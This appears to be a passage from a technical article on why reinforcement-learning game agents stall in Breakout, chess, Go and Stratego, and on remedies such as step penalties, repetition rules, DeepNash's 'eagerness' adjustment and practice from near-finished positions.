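In this example, only a penalty between about 0.004 and 0.019 makes the agent try to win. With a lower penalty the agent still stalls, and with a higher one it gives up. The right range depends on the agent's skill, which changes during training.

Step costs work badly in Breakout because losing the last ball carries no penalty. Suppose the agent is on its last ball, with one brick left, and is certain to hit that brick after 400 decisions. With γ = 0.99 and a step cost of c per decision, the brick is now worth 0.018 and the step costs add up to about 98c. If c is above 0.0002, the agent does better to drop the ball at once. A penalty for lost balls would prevent this, but it would also discourage difficult shots.

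A step penalty might still help an agent learn. It pushes the value of a loop below zero, so actions still estimated at zero look better. Pardo and colleagues used a grid task with a penalty of 1 per step and every estimate starting at 0, so untried actions looked better than those the agent had already tried. Their agent kept a separate estimate for every position and action. A neural network is less dependable here, because lowering one estimate may lower the others too.

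If stalling earns more reward than finishing, potential-based shaping cannot fix that, because it never changes which policy is best. It can help an agent learn to finish when finishing is already the best policy.

### Rules against repetition

Board games deal with stalling through rules that forbid repeating a position or specify a result when it happens. Chess players can claim a draw in some situations, and a game is drawn automatically after 75 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, unless the last move gives checkmate.

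*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) proves that repetition rules do not change whether a chess position is a win, a loss or a draw under perfect play. A player who can force a win can do so without ever repeating a position. Because the number of positions is finite, the game can't continue forever without a repetition, so such a player must eventually win. The rules affect only a player who fails to make progress, by turning their winning position into a draw.

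The rule therefore favors finishing over shuffling, but only for an agent that can detect its own repetition. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) describes SOLIS, a chess agent that chooses moves using only the current position. In one game it reached a winning position against Stockfish and then allowed a draw by repetition. SOLIS also rates checkmate in one move and checkmate in 20 equally because both are certain wins. The longer route gives its opponent more chances to escape.

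Go's ko rule bans a move that would restore the position from just before the opponent's last move, and many versions of the rules ban any move that recreates an earlier board position. The broader ban makes endless loops impossible, whatever the agent has learned.

Competitive Stratego has two rules that limit repetition. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) explains that a piece may not cross the same boundary between two squares on more than three consecutive turns. The second rule prevents endless chases by banning any threat that restores a position from earlier in the same chase, with one exception for stepping straight back. Games on the main website for online play also end in a draw after 200 moves without a battle.

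Sokota and colleagues built both bans into the simulator in which they trained their Stratego agent, Ataraxos. The simulator enforces the first by storing the last four positions of each player's most recently moved piece, and the second by checking the history of the board. The agent can't choose forbidden moves, so it doesn't have to learn to avoid them. Ataraxos later beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful human player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws.

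The bans still allow some stalling. DeepNash often threatened a weaker enemy piece by moving its own piece back and forth between two squares for as long as the rules allowed. This annoyed human opponents, and DeepNash drew some games it could have won. A win was worth more than a draw, so drawing those games was a failure of learning.

Its developers fixed the problem without retraining the network. After three back-and-forth threats, they allowed DeepNash only single threats against the same piece in the same small area, unless it had no other move. They also changed what the network could see of the clock. DeepNash played under a rule that declared a draw after 200 moves without an attack, and the network received a number r that rose from 0 to 1 as that draw approached. The developers replaced it with

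r′ = 1 − (1 − r)²

so that after 100 quiet moves the network received 0.75 instead of 0.5, as if 150 moves had passed. They call this setting "eagerness". It presumably works because the network had learned to act as the draw drew near, much as the Leela version with the shuffling habit made progress just before the 50-move limit. An agent that had never learned to win from such a position would gain nothing from an earlier deadline.

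DeepNash also shows a disadvantage of using randomness against stalls. Its policy gave small probabilities to obvious blunders, so an opponent could avoid battles and make waiting moves until DeepNash blundered. If the chance of a blunder is 0.1% per move, DeepNash would make at least one in 63% of games in which it moved 1,000 times. The developers therefore removed every action with a probability below 3%. However, a Breakout agent may need such an unlikely action to escape from a loop, so the best amount of randomness depends on how harmful a mistake is.

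### Forcing a start and practising the finish

A Breakout agent can stall the game by never pressing fire, but this is easy to fix. The Farama Foundation lists eight Atari games that stay frozen until the player presses a button or moves, and recommends that the researcher's program do this right after each reset. In six of them, including Breakout, the program must do it again whenever the player loses a life.

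Tennis is on the same list, and a forced serve would also give the agent the practice it misses by refusing to serve. However, the program uses knowledge of the particular game. SABER forbids agents from using information about lives, so a researcher who follows it could not use the full remedy.

Practice with a nearly empty wall most directly addresses the cause of the Breakout loop. Pardo and colleagues describe a common training method that starts the agent close to its goal and gradually moves the starting point further away. In Breakout, the first games might have one brick that the agent could easily hit within 20 decisions. At γ = 0.99, that brick is worth 0.82, compared with 0.018 for one that takes 400 decisions, so the network gets a much clearer signal about which returns of the ball hit it. Later games could move the brick to harder places and then add more bricks.

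The method requires software that can edit the game, such as ToyBox, and the agent might learn to handle only the layouts it has practised. None of the three groups that saw Breakout agents stall tried the method. It would also not help a Pong agent that earns no reward for scoring.
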